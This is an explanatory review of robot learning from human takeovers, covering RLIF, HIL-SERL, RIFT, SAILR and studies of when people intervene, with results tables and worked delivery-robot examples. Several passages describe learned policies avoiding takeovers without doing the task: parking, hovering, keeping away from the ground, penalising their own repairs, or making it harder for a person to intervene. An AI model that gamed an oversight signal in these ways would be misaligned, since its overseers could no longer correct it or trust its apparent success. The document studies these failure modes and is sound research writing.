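In the main experiments, the supervisor consisted of two programs: one supplied the corrections, and the other, a reference value function, determined when to take over by comparing the value of the supervisor's action with that of the robot's. The supervisor took over with a probability of about 0.95 if its action was better by more than a small margin (about 3 per cent in practice), and about 0.05 otherwise. Using separate programs let Luo and colleagues model a person who can see that something is going wrong but cannot do the task well. For comparison, they also tried takeovers at random moments.

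The tasks were turning a pen with a simulated robot hand and making a two-legged walker or a one-legged hopper move forward. The pen scores are success rates in per cent. For the legged robots, a score of 100 corresponds to an excellent policy.

| Task | Supervisor's own skill | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
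| Pen | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Pen | 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| Pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Walker | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 112.7 |
| Walker | 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 69.7 |
| Walker | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 19.7 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 86.9 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 24.4 |

With value-based takeovers, RLIF did well regardless of the supervisor's skill. The hopper learned to score 108 from a supervisor that scored 15, while a hopper trained to copy that supervisor's corrections scored 25. This is the strongest evidence for RLIF's central claim that a robot can learn more from when a supervisor takes over than from what the supervisor then does.

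The comparison with HG-DAgger is uneven, however. In the main column, HG-DAgger received takeovers whenever the robot's action differed enough from the supervisor's, so a poor supervisor also chose poor moments. RLIF had a good judge of when to step in, which HG-DAgger lacked. When both methods received random takeovers, they performed about equally on average for the walker, HG-DAgger did slightly better for the pen, and RLIF was clearly ahead only for the hopper. Much of RLIF's advantage therefore came from the judge, as Luo and colleagues' argument implies, so the table does not isolate the effect of the learning method.

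Luo and colleagues tested how much the judge matters by giving the walker's supervisor reference value functions of different quality. With the least skilled supervisor, the robot scored 102.9 when the reference came from an excellent policy, 66.8 when it came from a mediocre one and 33.6 when it came from a bad one. With the excellent reference, replacing the least skilled supervisor with the most skilled one raised the score only from 102.9 to 109.0. They also prove a bound on how far RLIF's policy can fall short, which again depends on when the supervisor takes over.

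The hopper learned something even from random takeovers, whose timing contains no information about its mistakes. This is probably because the penalties fell only on the robot's own steps. The recordings also contained the supervisor's steps and a set of expert demonstrations, all with a reward of 0. A robot that minimises penalties on such data will favour the actions of the supervisor and the expert demonstrators, indirectly copying them. The results varied a lot from run to run, as one would expect if success depended on what those actions happened to be.

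### A person with a 3D mouse

Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF with a human supervisor and a real robot arm. In one task the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using only camera images. In the other it had to hook a folded cloth and pull it open. The robot acted ten times a second, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds. The supervisor took control as soon as they touched a 3D mouse, and the software gave the robot's previous step a reward of −1.

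The robot started with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets, it inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20. Nobody had to write a reward for a properly unfolded cloth, which would have been hard.

The robot could have kept its penalties low by holding still until the five seconds ran out. It evidently didn't, probably because the operator stepped in whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly, which included hovering above the hole. If the operator had intervened only to prevent damage, a motionless robot would have received no penalties.

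Later tests were less favourable. When Zhang and colleagues trained a robot to insert a USB plug, RLIF did poorly. They suggest that the operator could not see the plug well enough to take over at the right moment. The peg and plug tasks are similar, so RLIF's success seems to depend on ordinary details such as how well the operator can see. *MILE* (2025) found that copying methods did somewhat better than RLIF in simulated experiments designed around a handful of takeovers. That is plausible, because each takeover gives RLIF a single −1, while a copying method gets a complete action for every step of the correction. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that a variant of RLIF with an added constraint did consistently better, most of all when the prior policy was good and the takeovers revealed little.

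### Combining the penalty with a reward for success

RLIF needs no task reward, but many newer methods add one. Zhang and colleagues give +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. A robot that does nothing avoids the penalty but earns nothing, while a robot that succeeds after two takeovers still earns a total of 8 points.

The same work shows that a robot can become too cautious even when its rewards stay the same. The success reward is much larger than any other reward or penalty, so it produces large errors in the value estimates. The standard training formula limits how much any one error can change the network, and Zhang and colleagues raised this limit to match the reward. When they restored the standard limit, success at arranging boxes fell by 30.7 per cent, and safety violations also fell. The robot now learned more slowly from the success reward, and it had become more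 cautious and no longer made enough progress to finish.

Their full method reached 94 per cent success on that task, which they report as a 44 per cent improvement over RLIF. The method estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average. During practice it picks the action whose bad outcomes are least bad, which steers it away even from actions that only sometimes lead to a takeover. This makes the robot avoid takeovers more strongly than RLIF does, so the success reward has to offset a stronger tendency to avoid them.

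*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, strongest on the last one and weaker further back, because earlier steps are less certain to have contributed. The backup partly undoes this. Suppose the penalties on three steps are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, counting backwards from the takeover, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each step then carries its own penalty plus the discounted penalties that follow it:

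- last step: −1
- the one before: −0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.8
- the one before that: −0.81 + 0.9 × (−1.8) = −2.43

The earliest of the three, about which the designer was least sure, gets the lowest value. A designer who wants actions further from the takeover to receive less blame can rely on the discount, as RLIF does. *Res-HIL* penalises only the first few takeovers in each episode and keeps the penalty small relative to the reward for success, perhaps because such sums grow quickly. Without this cap, an early policy that needed many takeovers could lose more from them than it could gain by finishing the task. The cap also means that any later takeovers in the episode carry no penalty.

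The timing of the penalty also matters. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to wipe a whiteboard from recordings that included takeovers. After taking over, the operator needs a moment to line up with the robot's posture, and the default was to place the penalty at the end of that adjustment. Moving it to the start of the takeover lowered the success rate from 65 to 50 per cent with the other settings equal. With the early penalty, the learner treated the operator's adjustments as part of the recovery and gave them too high a value. RLIF places its penalty even earlier, on the step before the takeover. Its operator steered with a 3D mouse and may have needed less time to adjust. The ROVE result suggests that the best timing depends on the controls.

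*UniIntervene* (2026) subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward for each step at which a person intervenes. The penalty reflects the person's effort as much as the robot's mistake, so it would be justified even if the takeover were nobody's fault. A robot trained this way can reduce the penalty by doing the task better or by making it harder for a person to intervene.

### Learning from corrections without a penalty

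Jianlan Luo and Sergey Levine, who had worked on RLIF, took a different approach a year later. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which a person still takes over and the robot still learns by reinforcement, but the takeover carries no penalty. Instead, a separate network uses camera images to detect whether the task is complete, and the robot gets a positive reward if it is and 0 otherwise. Tasks that involve grasping also carry a small penalty for using the gripper needlessly.

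HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data. The first starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot's own steps during practice go only into the second, while the supervisor's corrections go into both. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so corrections make up a larger share of the batches than of the data collected. The learner is again RLPD, which gives a correction a high value only if the correction leads towards success.

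The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf with one arm and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Nearly all of them took between one and two and a half hours of training, after which HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Policies trained by copying succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average. For ten of the twelve tasks in that average, the copying policy was HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers, so the difference comes from how the robots used the corrections. HIL-SERL was also faster, at 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, whereas a copied policy works at the person's pace.

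The system needed the corrections to do the harder tasks reliably. Luo and colleagues also trained it without corrections, using 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number. It still flipped an object in a pan every time, but its success rate at inserting the memory card fell to 48 per cent, and it never assembled the car dashboard.

Takeovers fell to zero during training, so a robot can learn to need no correction without being penalized for it. This decline is weaker evidence of skill than the test trials, though, because the operators deliberately intervened less as the robot improved. Takeovers did not decline steadily with HG-DAgger.

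HIL-SERL's success weakens the argument that takeovers should be penalised because rewards are hard to specify. Luo and colleagues needed only about 1,200 labelled examples, collected in around five minutes, to train the network that recognises success. That works for a task with a visible end state, such as a card in its slot. Driving along a pavement has no such end state. A parcel at the right door shows that the robot arrived, but not how often it frightened somebody on the way, and a takeover may be the only signal of that.

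Without a penalty, if the supervisor regularly takes over and finishes the task, the success reward raises the estimated value of the robot's earlier actions, including the ones that made the rescue necessary. Suppose the delivery robot gets +1 for each delivery and the supervisor always rescues it at the kerb. Drifting to the kerb then still leads to a delivery, so it has a positive value, lower than that of driving straight only because of the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rescue that adds 25 steps reduces the value of the delivery by about 22 per cent. If the robot would have been slower by itself, the rescue may even raise the value. Luo and colleagues warn operators against long takeovers that end in success because they inflate the value estimates and make training unstable. They advise giving short, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore.

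*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also reports that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well HIL-SERL learned. Under its written procedure, operators let the attempt run until time is up after a severe error, without helping, so the robot learns what its mistakes lead to when nobody corrects them. The operator takes over from the start and demonstrates the whole task only after five failures in a row. This wastes a few attempts on a tabletop, where the arm's movement has safety limits, but a supervisor at the kerb cannot let the delivery robot learn from uncorrected mistakes in the road.

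## When does avoiding takeovers amount to doing the task well?

Avoiding takeovers amounts to doing the task well if the supervisor takes over from every policy that does the task badly and leaves at least one good policy alone. A supervisor who steps in only to prevent accidents doesn't meet the first condition, and a very nervous one may not meet the second.

### Deliver, park or drive into the road

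Suppose the delivery robot has only three policies: deliver the parcel, park where it is, or drive into the road. The true reward, which the robot never sees, is 1 for delivering, 0 for parking and −1 for driving into the road. The robot learns only from a penalty of −1 for each journey with a takeover. The table shows this penalty under three intervention rules.

| Policy | True reward | Only the road triggers a takeover | Every departure from good driving does | Any movement does |
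|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Park | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Drive into the road | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a delivery robot is penalized whenever its supervisor takes over. If the supervisor takes over only because of problems on the road, the robot can avoid penalties by either parking or delivering, and the penalties give it no reason to prefer one. If the supervisor takes over at every departure from good driving, including staying parked, the robot can avoid penalties only by delivering. If the supervisor stops the robot whenever it moves, it can avoid them only by staying parked. A fully trained robot has no takeovers in any of these cases, so the number of takeovers doesn't show whether it delivers anything.

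### RLIF's condition and its bound

Luo and colleagues assume a supervisor close to the one who notices every departure from good driving. As in their main experiments, the supervisor judges the robot by a separate reference policy. The supervisor takes over, with a probability β, when the robot's action is worse than the reference policy's action by more than a margin δ:

Q(s, reference action) − Q(s, robot's action) > δ

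Both values assume that the reference policy controls the robot from the next step on. When the difference is within the margin, the supervisor still takes over by mistake with probability 1 − β. If β is above one half, the robot gets the fewest takeovers by staying within the margin in every situation.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much true reward such a robot can lose, compared with the best possible policy:

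V(best) − V(robot) ≤ min{V(best) − V(reference), V(best) − V(supervisor)} + δε / (1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the shortfall of the reference policy or of the supervisor's own policy, whichever is smaller. If the supervisor judges the robot by a mediocre standard, the theorem guarantees only mediocre driving.

The second term is how much the robot can lose because of the margin, δ. ε is the share of steps on which the robot acts differently from the reference policy, or the share on which it acts differently from the supervisor's policy, whichever is larger. On each such step the robot can lose up to δ without provoking a takeover. Adding up these losses over the journey, with later ones discounted, gives δε + γδε + γ²δε + ..., which equals δε / (1 − γ). Suppose a delivery is worth 1, δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the second term is 0.04, or 4 per cent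 of the delivery's value. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 0.2.

Even if the supervisor tolerates only a small loss at each step, a robot can avoid takeovers without ever doing the task. Suppose the robot earns its reward only on delivery, and the discount factor is 0.99. Standing still for one step and then driving as the reference policy would delays the delivery by one step, which reduces its value by 1 per cent. The simulated supervisor in Luo and colleagues' experiments tolerated differences of about 3 per cent, so it would let the robot stand still at every step. This is consistent with the theorem. With a margin of 0.01 and a robot that differs from the reference policy at every step, the second term is 0.01 × 1 / 0.01 = 1, the full value of the delivery. A person would probably notice a robot that had not moved for a minute, but the assumed supervisor judges one step at a time.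 People may not take over by anything like this rule, and Zhang and colleagues designed their method for people who intervene inconsistently.

The theorem also leaves some of RLIF's success unexplained. It assumes that the supervisor would not take over from their own policy. If the margin is small, that policy must be nearly as good as the reference policy. The hopper learned to score 108 from a supervisor that scored 15, which did not meet this condition. A wider margin could include that supervisor, but it would also let the robot be just as bad. The simulated supervisor also compared the robot's action with its own, whereas the proof uses the reference policy's action, and a poor supervisor sets a lower standard. The hopper's score is therefore evidence that the method can work outside the theorem's conditions, though the robot also trained on expert demonstrations, which may have helped.

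Luo and colleagues derive a similar upper limit for DAgger, with only the supervisor's shortfall in the first term, and conclude that RLIF is at least as good. Comparing upper limits doesn't establish this, because a method with a higher limit can still do better in practice. They also derive the DAgger limit for a policy that minimises takeovers, whereas DAgger copies the supervisor.

The paper's appendix proves that a wider margin leaves a larger set of policies that avoid takeovers, although the lemma as worded states the reverse. It therefore matters more which of these policies the robot learns as the margin widens.

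### The policies that avoid takeovers

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, by Ethan Pronovost, Khimya Khetarpal and Siddhartha Srinivasa, describes this set for any intervention rule. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the robot takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted.

Suppose the delivery robot picks one of three policies at random before each journey: delivering, parking or driving into the road. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the possible mixtures form a triangle with one pure policy at each corner. If only driving into the road triggers a takeover, the expected number of takeovers equals the probability of doing so, which is zero all along the edge between delivering and parking. A robot in the middle of this edge delivers half the time, parks half the time, earns 0.5 on average and never triggers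 a takeover. If every departure from good driving triggers one, the expected number is zero only at the corner where the robot always delivers.

With more situations and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a solid with flat sides in many dimensions. The robot's expected takeovers are still a weighted sum of the coordinates:

expected takeovers = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × q(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the robot spends taking action a in situation s, and q is the intervention rule. Such a sum is lowest at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side, like the part of a solid block that touches the table it is set down on. Pronovost and colleagues call the part where takeovers are fewest the minimal-intervention face, even if it is a single point.

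A robot that minimises takeovers may have to avoid an action even if the supervisor never takes over in response to the action itself. For example, if a driveway leads only to places where a takeover is unavoidable, the robot has to avoid the driveway too.

Informativeness depends on how much the true reward r* varies across the face:

gap = largest value of the sum over all s and a of [d(s, a) − d′(s, a)] × r*(s, a), for any d and d′ on the face

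This gap is the true reward of the best policy on the face minus that of the worst. A small gap means the rule is informative. For the delivery robot, the gap is 1 if only the road triggers takeovers, because delivering earns 1 and parking earns 0. The gap is 0 if every departure from good driving triggers a takeover.

If the gap is small, every policy on the face is nearly as good as the best one there, so it hardly matters which one the robot learns. If the face contains more than one kind of behaviour, Pronovost and colleagues prove that no method of choosing between them suits every task, because some true reward would always make another choice better. The robot then needs information about the task from a source other than the takeovers.

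However, a gap of zero doesn't guarantee good performance. If any movement triggers a takeover, parking is the only policy on the face and the gap is again zero, so this takeover rule scores as well under the formula as one that leaves only delivering on the face. Several of the proofs assume that some policy avoids takeovers altogether, but parking satisfies that assumption. Unless the supervisor leaves some good policy alone, the formula doesn't show whether the robot will do the task well.

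The same work contains a test that takes this into account by comparing the robot with an expert. A small training step moves the robot's policy towards the expert's if

sum over all s and a of q(s, a) × [d(robot) − d(expert)] > 0

This means the supervisor would take over from the robot more often than from the expert. Suppose the robot delivers on 60 per cent of journeys, parks on 10 per cent and drives into the road on 30 per cent, while the expert always delivers. If only driving into the road triggers takeovers, the difference in takeover rates is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, so training starts in the right direction even though delivering and parking tie under the rule. If any movement triggers them, the difference is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and training starts by moving the robot away from the expert's behaviour. The test does not show where a long course of training ends up.

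### Staying close to a prior policy

When several policies avoid takeovers equally well, other features of the learning algorithm determine which one the robot learns. The algorithm behind RLIF adds a small bonus for varied behaviour, so it favours the most random of these policies. If people took over only when the delivery robot went onto the road, it would deliver half the time and park half the time.

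Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), breaks the tie by keeping the robot close to its prior policy. It minimises

expected takeovers + ω × difference from the prior policy

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that grows as the robot favours actions to which the prior policy gave a low probability. The number ω sets how much this counts. For a single choice, such as picking one of the three policies before a journey, the solution is simple:

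new probability is proportional to prior probability × e^(−q/ω)

Suppose the prior policy delivers with probability 0.6, parks with probability 0.1 and drives into the road with probability 0.3, and only driving into the road triggers takeovers. With ω = 0.5, RIFT multiplies the road's 0.3 by e⁻², or about 0.14, and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 0.81 for delivering, 0.14 for parking and 0.05 for the road. As ω approaches zero, so does the road's probability, and the others approach 0.86 and 0.14. The robot remains six times as likely to deliver as to park, because the takeovers contain no information about that choice.

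In training, the robot starts with the prior policy and runs until the supervisor presses an emergency stop. The software then assigns the same rewards as in RLIF, and an off-policy learner updates the policy. The supervisor doesn't have to show the robot what to do.

The learner must not treat a takeover as the end of all future reward. When Pronovost and colleagues treated takeovers this way and set the penalty for them to zero, the robot still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. Kendall and colleagues' car learned from the same effect, because after a takeover it lost the distance it could still have driven. RIFT avoids this effect by including the estimated value of what would have followed the takeover, so the step is worth −1 + γ × the value of the next situation.

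RIFT's ideal solution provably never has more expected takeovers than the prior policy, and it has fewer unless the prior policy already had as few as possible. RLIF lacks this guarantee, since a large enough bonus for varied behaviour can make takeovers more frequent. Neither method guarantees better performance on the task. For example, if any movement triggers a takeover, RIFT will train a robot that previously made deliveries to park instead.

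A prior policy helps only if it contains information about the task that the takeovers lack. If it chooses among the three policies with equal probability, RIFT gives the same result as RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues also produced a less obvious failure by training a prior policy from scratch on nothing but takeovers. It succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that, because the policy had already learned everything it could from the takeovers. An overly cautious prior policy would be worse. If the delivery robot starts with probabilities of 0.1 for delivering, 0.6 for parking and 0.3 for the road, ruling out the road makes it park on about 86 per cent of journeys.

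### Landing, or avoiding the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested these predictions in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft must land on a pad. In one test, the supervisor stopped the craft only if it was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF and RIFT both learned to avoid takeovers, RLIF by keeping the craft away from the ground and RIFT by landing it. RLIF's behaviour also varied widely between training runs, as expected when the penalties don't favour one way of avoiding takeovers over another.

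RIFT's failures also reflected what the supervisor ignored. When the intervention rules covered only the horizontal dimension, the failures were crashes into the ground. In another test, the supervisor also stopped descents that the expert itself would have made. In response, RIFT approached the pad very slowly and sometimes circled round for a second attempt after the first failed. Neither the expert nor the prior policy did this, so a robot kept close to a prior policy can still behave in ways the policy does not.

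Most of the other tests used a supervisor like the one in Luo and colleagues' theorem, with margins of 1, 3 or 5 points. At the discount factor of 0.99 used here, the theorem's second term allows a loss of up to 100 times the margin if the robot differs from the reference policy at every step. That is 100 points for the narrowest margin and 500 for the widest, while a landing counts as successful at 200 points. The comparison is rough because the theorem discounts later rewards and the game's score does not. Still, it suggests that avoiding takeovers guarantees little about performance at the widest margin, which may be why RIFT's advantage over RLIF was greatest when the takeovers provided the least information.

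Late takeovers did even more damage to RLIF. Its success rate fell from 62 per cent with no delay to 1 per cent when each takeover came 32 steps late. A late takeover puts the penalty on a later action, which may have been a good one. RIFT succeeded in about 99 per cent of attempts even with a delay of 64 steps, presumably because the prior policy already contained much of what it needed to land.

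RIFT also worked well with a supervisor who missed most mistakes. When the supervisor failed to react on 99 per cent of the steps that called for a takeover, RIFT's success rate fell only from 99 to 95 per cent, while RLIF's fell from 66 to 20. If the supervisor misses mistakes at random, the average penalty shrinks but still falls on the same actions. A supervisor who always missed mistakes in the same place would remove the penalty there.

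False alarms were harder to handle because each one ended the flight. When they interrupted 99 per cent of flights that should have been left alone, RIFT succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts and RLIF in 59 per cent.

These experiments test the theory better than they test the methods as people would use them. Every supervisor was simulated, and most were built from a policy already trained on the true reward. The version of RLIF tested here learned only from emergency stops, whereas Luo and colleagues' robots also learned from the supervisor's corrections, which can contain information about the task. The Lunar Lander result shows that penalties alone can teach a robot to avoid the task, but the original RLIF might have learned to land.

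### Keeping a reward for the task

A reward for the task can also break the tie. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) consider a robot that earns such a reward while a supervisor stops it whenever it enters a situation that an expert would never visit. The robot keeps what it has earned so far but earns nothing more in that episode. They prove that the best policy under these conditions performs at least as well as the expert, even without the supervisor.

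The proof relies on the supervisor never stopping the expert, which means the expert earns as much reward in training as it would without supervision. The best policy in training earns at least that much. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so removing the stops cannot reduce what that policy earns, and it still does at least as well as the expert. A parked delivery robot would also avoid every stop, but it would earn nothing, so it would no longer tie with one that delivers.

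If the supervisor also stops the robot in some situations that the expert does visit, the loss has a limit:

loss ≤ H × sum of h(s) over those situations

H is the number of steps in an episode, each worth at most 1 point, and h(s) is the probability that the expert visits situation s during the episode. If a journey takes 100 steps and the supervisor closes off a forecourt that the expert crosses on 2 per cent of journeys, the robot loses at most 100 × 0.02 = 2 of a possible 100 points.

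The success rewards in *Res-HIL* and in Zhang and colleagues' method break the tie in the same way, but somebody has to define success.

### Safe without a supervisor

Even with a task reward, a robot might accept an occasional takeover in return for more reward. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give conditions under which it won't. Their method, SAILR, uses a program as the supervisor. The program has a backup policy, such as braking, and an estimate of the risk of an accident. It overrides the robot's action if

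risk(s, robot's action) − risk(s, backup action) > η

Both estimates assume that the backup policy takes over from the next step. The program therefore reacts to how much danger the action adds, regardless of how dangerous the situation already is. If an accident has become unavoidable, no action adds much danger, and the program leaves the robot free to explore.

The learner receives the task reward, between 0 and 1 per step, until the program overrides an action. The learner then receives −1, and the episode ends for the learner. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy for this training problem never provokes an override if the penalty is below zero and the robot has, in every situation, at least one action that the program will not override.

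If a policy sometimes chooses a forbidden action, replacing that action with a permitted one removes the penalty and lets the robot continue, with no risk of negative rewards later. The new policy gets more reward, so the original was not the best. This holds for any penalty below zero, however small.

The second condition always holds if η is zero or more, because the least risky action available cannot be riskier than the backup action. If the condition fails, the robot might head for a situation where every action is forbidden, because the reward it collects on the way outweighs the penalty at the end.

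The trained robot is also nearly as safe without the supervisor as the backup policy. Its risk of an accident exceeds the backup policy's estimated risk by at most (η + σ) / (1 − γ), plus any amount by which training fell short of the best policy. Here σ is how far the risk estimates can understate the danger from one step to the next. Small errors add up, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a threshold η of 0.001 can add 0.1 to the risk.

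An experiment with a simulated running robot suggests that whether a robot learns to stay safe by itself depends on the supervisor. One part of the robot had to stay within a set range of heights. A simple supervisor, which predicted the height after the next action, kept that part within the range throughout training, but the trained robot was consistently unsafe once the supervisor was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this supervisor probably sometimes left the robot without a permitted action. A supervisor that planned several steps ahead produced robots that stayed safe by themselves.

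None of this guarantees that a robot that avoids overrides is useful, because the backup policy doesn't have to earn any reward. In another experiment, a simulated robot earned points for circling at high speed without leaving a permitted area, and its backup policy was to brake. A robot that always braked would never provoke an override. SAILR's robot earned more points than the robots trained by the competing methods, with far fewer safety violations, but it learned to move because circling earned points.

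How useful the robot can become depends on what the supervisor allows. Compared with any other policy, SAILR's robot loses at most 2P / (1 − γ) in task reward, again apart from any shortfall in training. Here γ is the discount factor and P is the discounted probability that the supervisor would override the other policy at some point. If γ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. If the supervisor would override a good delivery policy on 1 per cent of journeys, the robot loses at most 2 points compared with that policy. If the supervisor would override it almost at once on every journey, the limit is close to 200, which is more than the robot could lose anyway.

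With braking as the backup policy, this could easily happen. A moving delivery robot is nearly always a little more likely to hit something than a stationary one, so with η = 0 the program would override almost every movement. The designer can raise η to let the robot drive, but the guarantee then allows more risk. If each step of ordinary driving adds a risk of 0.00001, the designer has to set η at least that high, and the guarantee then allows about one extra accident in a thousand journeys.

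## When do people actually intervene?

Most of the supervisors in these experiments were programs that compared the robot's action with a better one and took over if the difference was large enough. RLIF's penalty suits these programs because it falls on the step just before the takeover. People intervene more slowly and less consistently, and sometimes they aren't watching.

### The same video, five times

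Zhang and colleagues tested how consistently people choose the moment to take over. They collected 100 videos of π0, a predecessor of π∗0.6, failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have intervened. More than half of the takeover times differed by more than ten frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 39 per cent differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13 per cent by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

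For the delivery robot, a third of a second is less than two steps, but 3.3 seconds is about 17 steps, which is longer than its whole drift towards the kerb.

The videos didn't change between viewings, so the differences came from the operators. Live supervision may well be less consistent, because these operators knew that every video showed a failure and, by the second viewing, where it occurred. On the other hand, hesitating had no consequences for them, which may have made their timing vary more. The percentages are rough because there were only two operators. They measure how much takeover times vary, not how late they are, since nobody established the right moment to intervene.

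### Stalled progress

In the *Q-OIL* study, people tended to step in when progress stalled. The eight participants, who had all controlled robots remotely before, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks by HIL-SERL, in 24 runs that produced about 200,000 steps. The researchers then trained a reference policy and value functions for each task and used them to examine the moments when people had stepped in.

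If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions at those moments should have been worse than its actions elsewhere, compared with the best action available. They were almost equally good. The difference lay in the preceding steps, over which the researchers measured

progress = V(current situation) − V(situation k steps earlier)

The value rises as the robot gets closer to finishing, so a result near zero means the robot has stalled, and a negative result means it has lost ground. For every participant, progress was lower before takeovers than at other times.

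The researchers also tried to predict takeovers in recordings they had set aside. Random predictions, made as often as people intervened, were right 8.4 per cent of the time. A rule based on bad actions was right 11.4 per cent of the time and predicted 45 per cent of the takeovers. A rule based on stalled progress did better, with 17.5 per cent of its predictions right and 61 per cent of the takeovers predicted. Most of its predictions were still wrong, so people either tolerated many stalls or were responding to something else.

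The participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the result partly reflects the instructions. The simulated arm also couldn't hurt anyone, and somebody watching a robot beside a road may react faster to a single dangerous move.

Unlike the supervisor in RLIF's theorem, a person who watches for progress would eventually take over from a robot that stood still, so a robot that learns from penalties could not avoid them indefinitely by doing nothing. But the −1 penalty falls on the last step before the takeover, which is no worse than the steps before it, so the penalty marks only when the person ran out of patience.

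The corrections were poor by the reference policy's standard. The researchers scored each human action by dividing the number of steps needed to finish after it by the number needed after the best action. Corrections averaged 3.16, and complete human demonstrations averaged 1.91. If the robot could finish in 20 steps after the best action, a score of 3.16 means it would need about 63. In 83 per cent of takeovers, the robot progressed more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1 per cent it ended up further from finishing than when the person stepped in.

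The learned value function may exaggerate this gap by underrating strategies that its own policy doesn't use. Participants sometimes used these, for example by grasping an object from the other side. The same bias should have affected the demonstrations, though, and they scored much better.

These findings also cast some doubt on results from simulated supervisors, including most of RLIF's. When four people supervised six training methods on two tasks, a simulated supervisor that reacted to stalls ranked the methods in exactly the same order as the human trials did. HG-DAgger did better with a simulated supervisor that reacted to bad actions, and HIL-SERL did better with one that took over at random. With only six methods, the exact match could be partly luck, but the ranking clearly depended on the rule for when the supervisor stepped in.

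### What a late takeover penalises

Suppose the delivery robot drifts left and then starts steering back by itself. The supervisor is slow to react to the drift and takes over three steps into the repair. RLIF gives the −1 to the third step of steering back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

- third step of steering back: −1
- second step: −0.9
- first step: −0.81
- last step of the drift: −0.73

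The repair gets lower values than the mistake. If the supervisor had already decided to take over, continuing left would have brought the same penalty, and with enough recordings the robot could learn that only avoiding the drift helps. But after a few takeovers, the recordings may show a penalty only after the repair, so the robot learns to avoid repairing its mistakes.

A fixed window fails differently, because it can miss the drift entirely. The 15 steps that Spencer and colleagues labelled as bad would cover three seconds of the delivery robot's driving. If the supervisor intervenes four seconds after the drift has ended, all 15 steps come after the drift. The robot then learns that its recovery was bad and that the drift was acceptable.

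### Comparing stretches of driving

A possible remedy is to compare whole stretches of driving instead of looking for the faulty step. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) assume that every action has a hidden cost, and that the supervisor takes over when the total cost over a recent stretch exceeds their tolerance. That tolerance is higher when the supervisor is distracted or trusts the robot to recover.

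After each takeover, the supervisor grades how late it was. Grade 1 means there was a minor mistake, 2 that there was a serious one that would soon have caused a crash, 3 that a crash was imminent, and 4 that it was too late to prevent one. The supervisor can grade takeovers even after all the driving is over, and choosing one of four grades is easier than estimating the delay in seconds.

The grades make some stretches comparable. A stretch that ended in a grade 3 takeover had a total cost above 3. If a supervisor with a tolerance of 2 left another stretch alone, its total cost was at most 2, so the first stretch was worse. A stretch that ended in a grade 1 takeover can't be compared with one left alone at a tolerance of 3, because either could have had the higher total cost.

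A network then learns a cost for each action. For any two stretches A and B, its costs imply

probability that A is worse = e^(total cost of A) / (e^(total cost of A) + e^(total cost of B))

With totals of 4 and 2, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the costs to make the known comparisons as probable as possible. Driving straight occurs both before takeovers and in stretches where the supervisor didn't intervene, so it should get a low cost. Drifting occurs mainly before takeovers, so it should get a high cost, even if the robot drove well for several seconds between the drift and the takeover. The robot learns to copy the corrections and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

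A policy trained with comparisons alone crashed or left the road in 99 per cent of runs on a simulated highway. Zhu and colleagues therefore also added random errors to the expert's actions and trained the network to give each altered action a penalty equal to the size of its error.

With both kinds of training and more than 2,200 takeovers by human experts, the failure rate on the highway was 34 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. Additional unsupervised drives, in which every crash automatically received grade 4, contributed to the improvement; without them, the rate was 50 per cent. It also helped that the supervisors reported their delays honestly. The researchers had asked them to become more tolerant as the policy improved, and when the training used this requested tolerance instead of their actual grades, the failure rate was 58 per cent. At a simulated intersection,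 the method completed the turn no more often than HG-DAgger and failed slightly less often, in 40 per cent of runs compared with 45 per cent.

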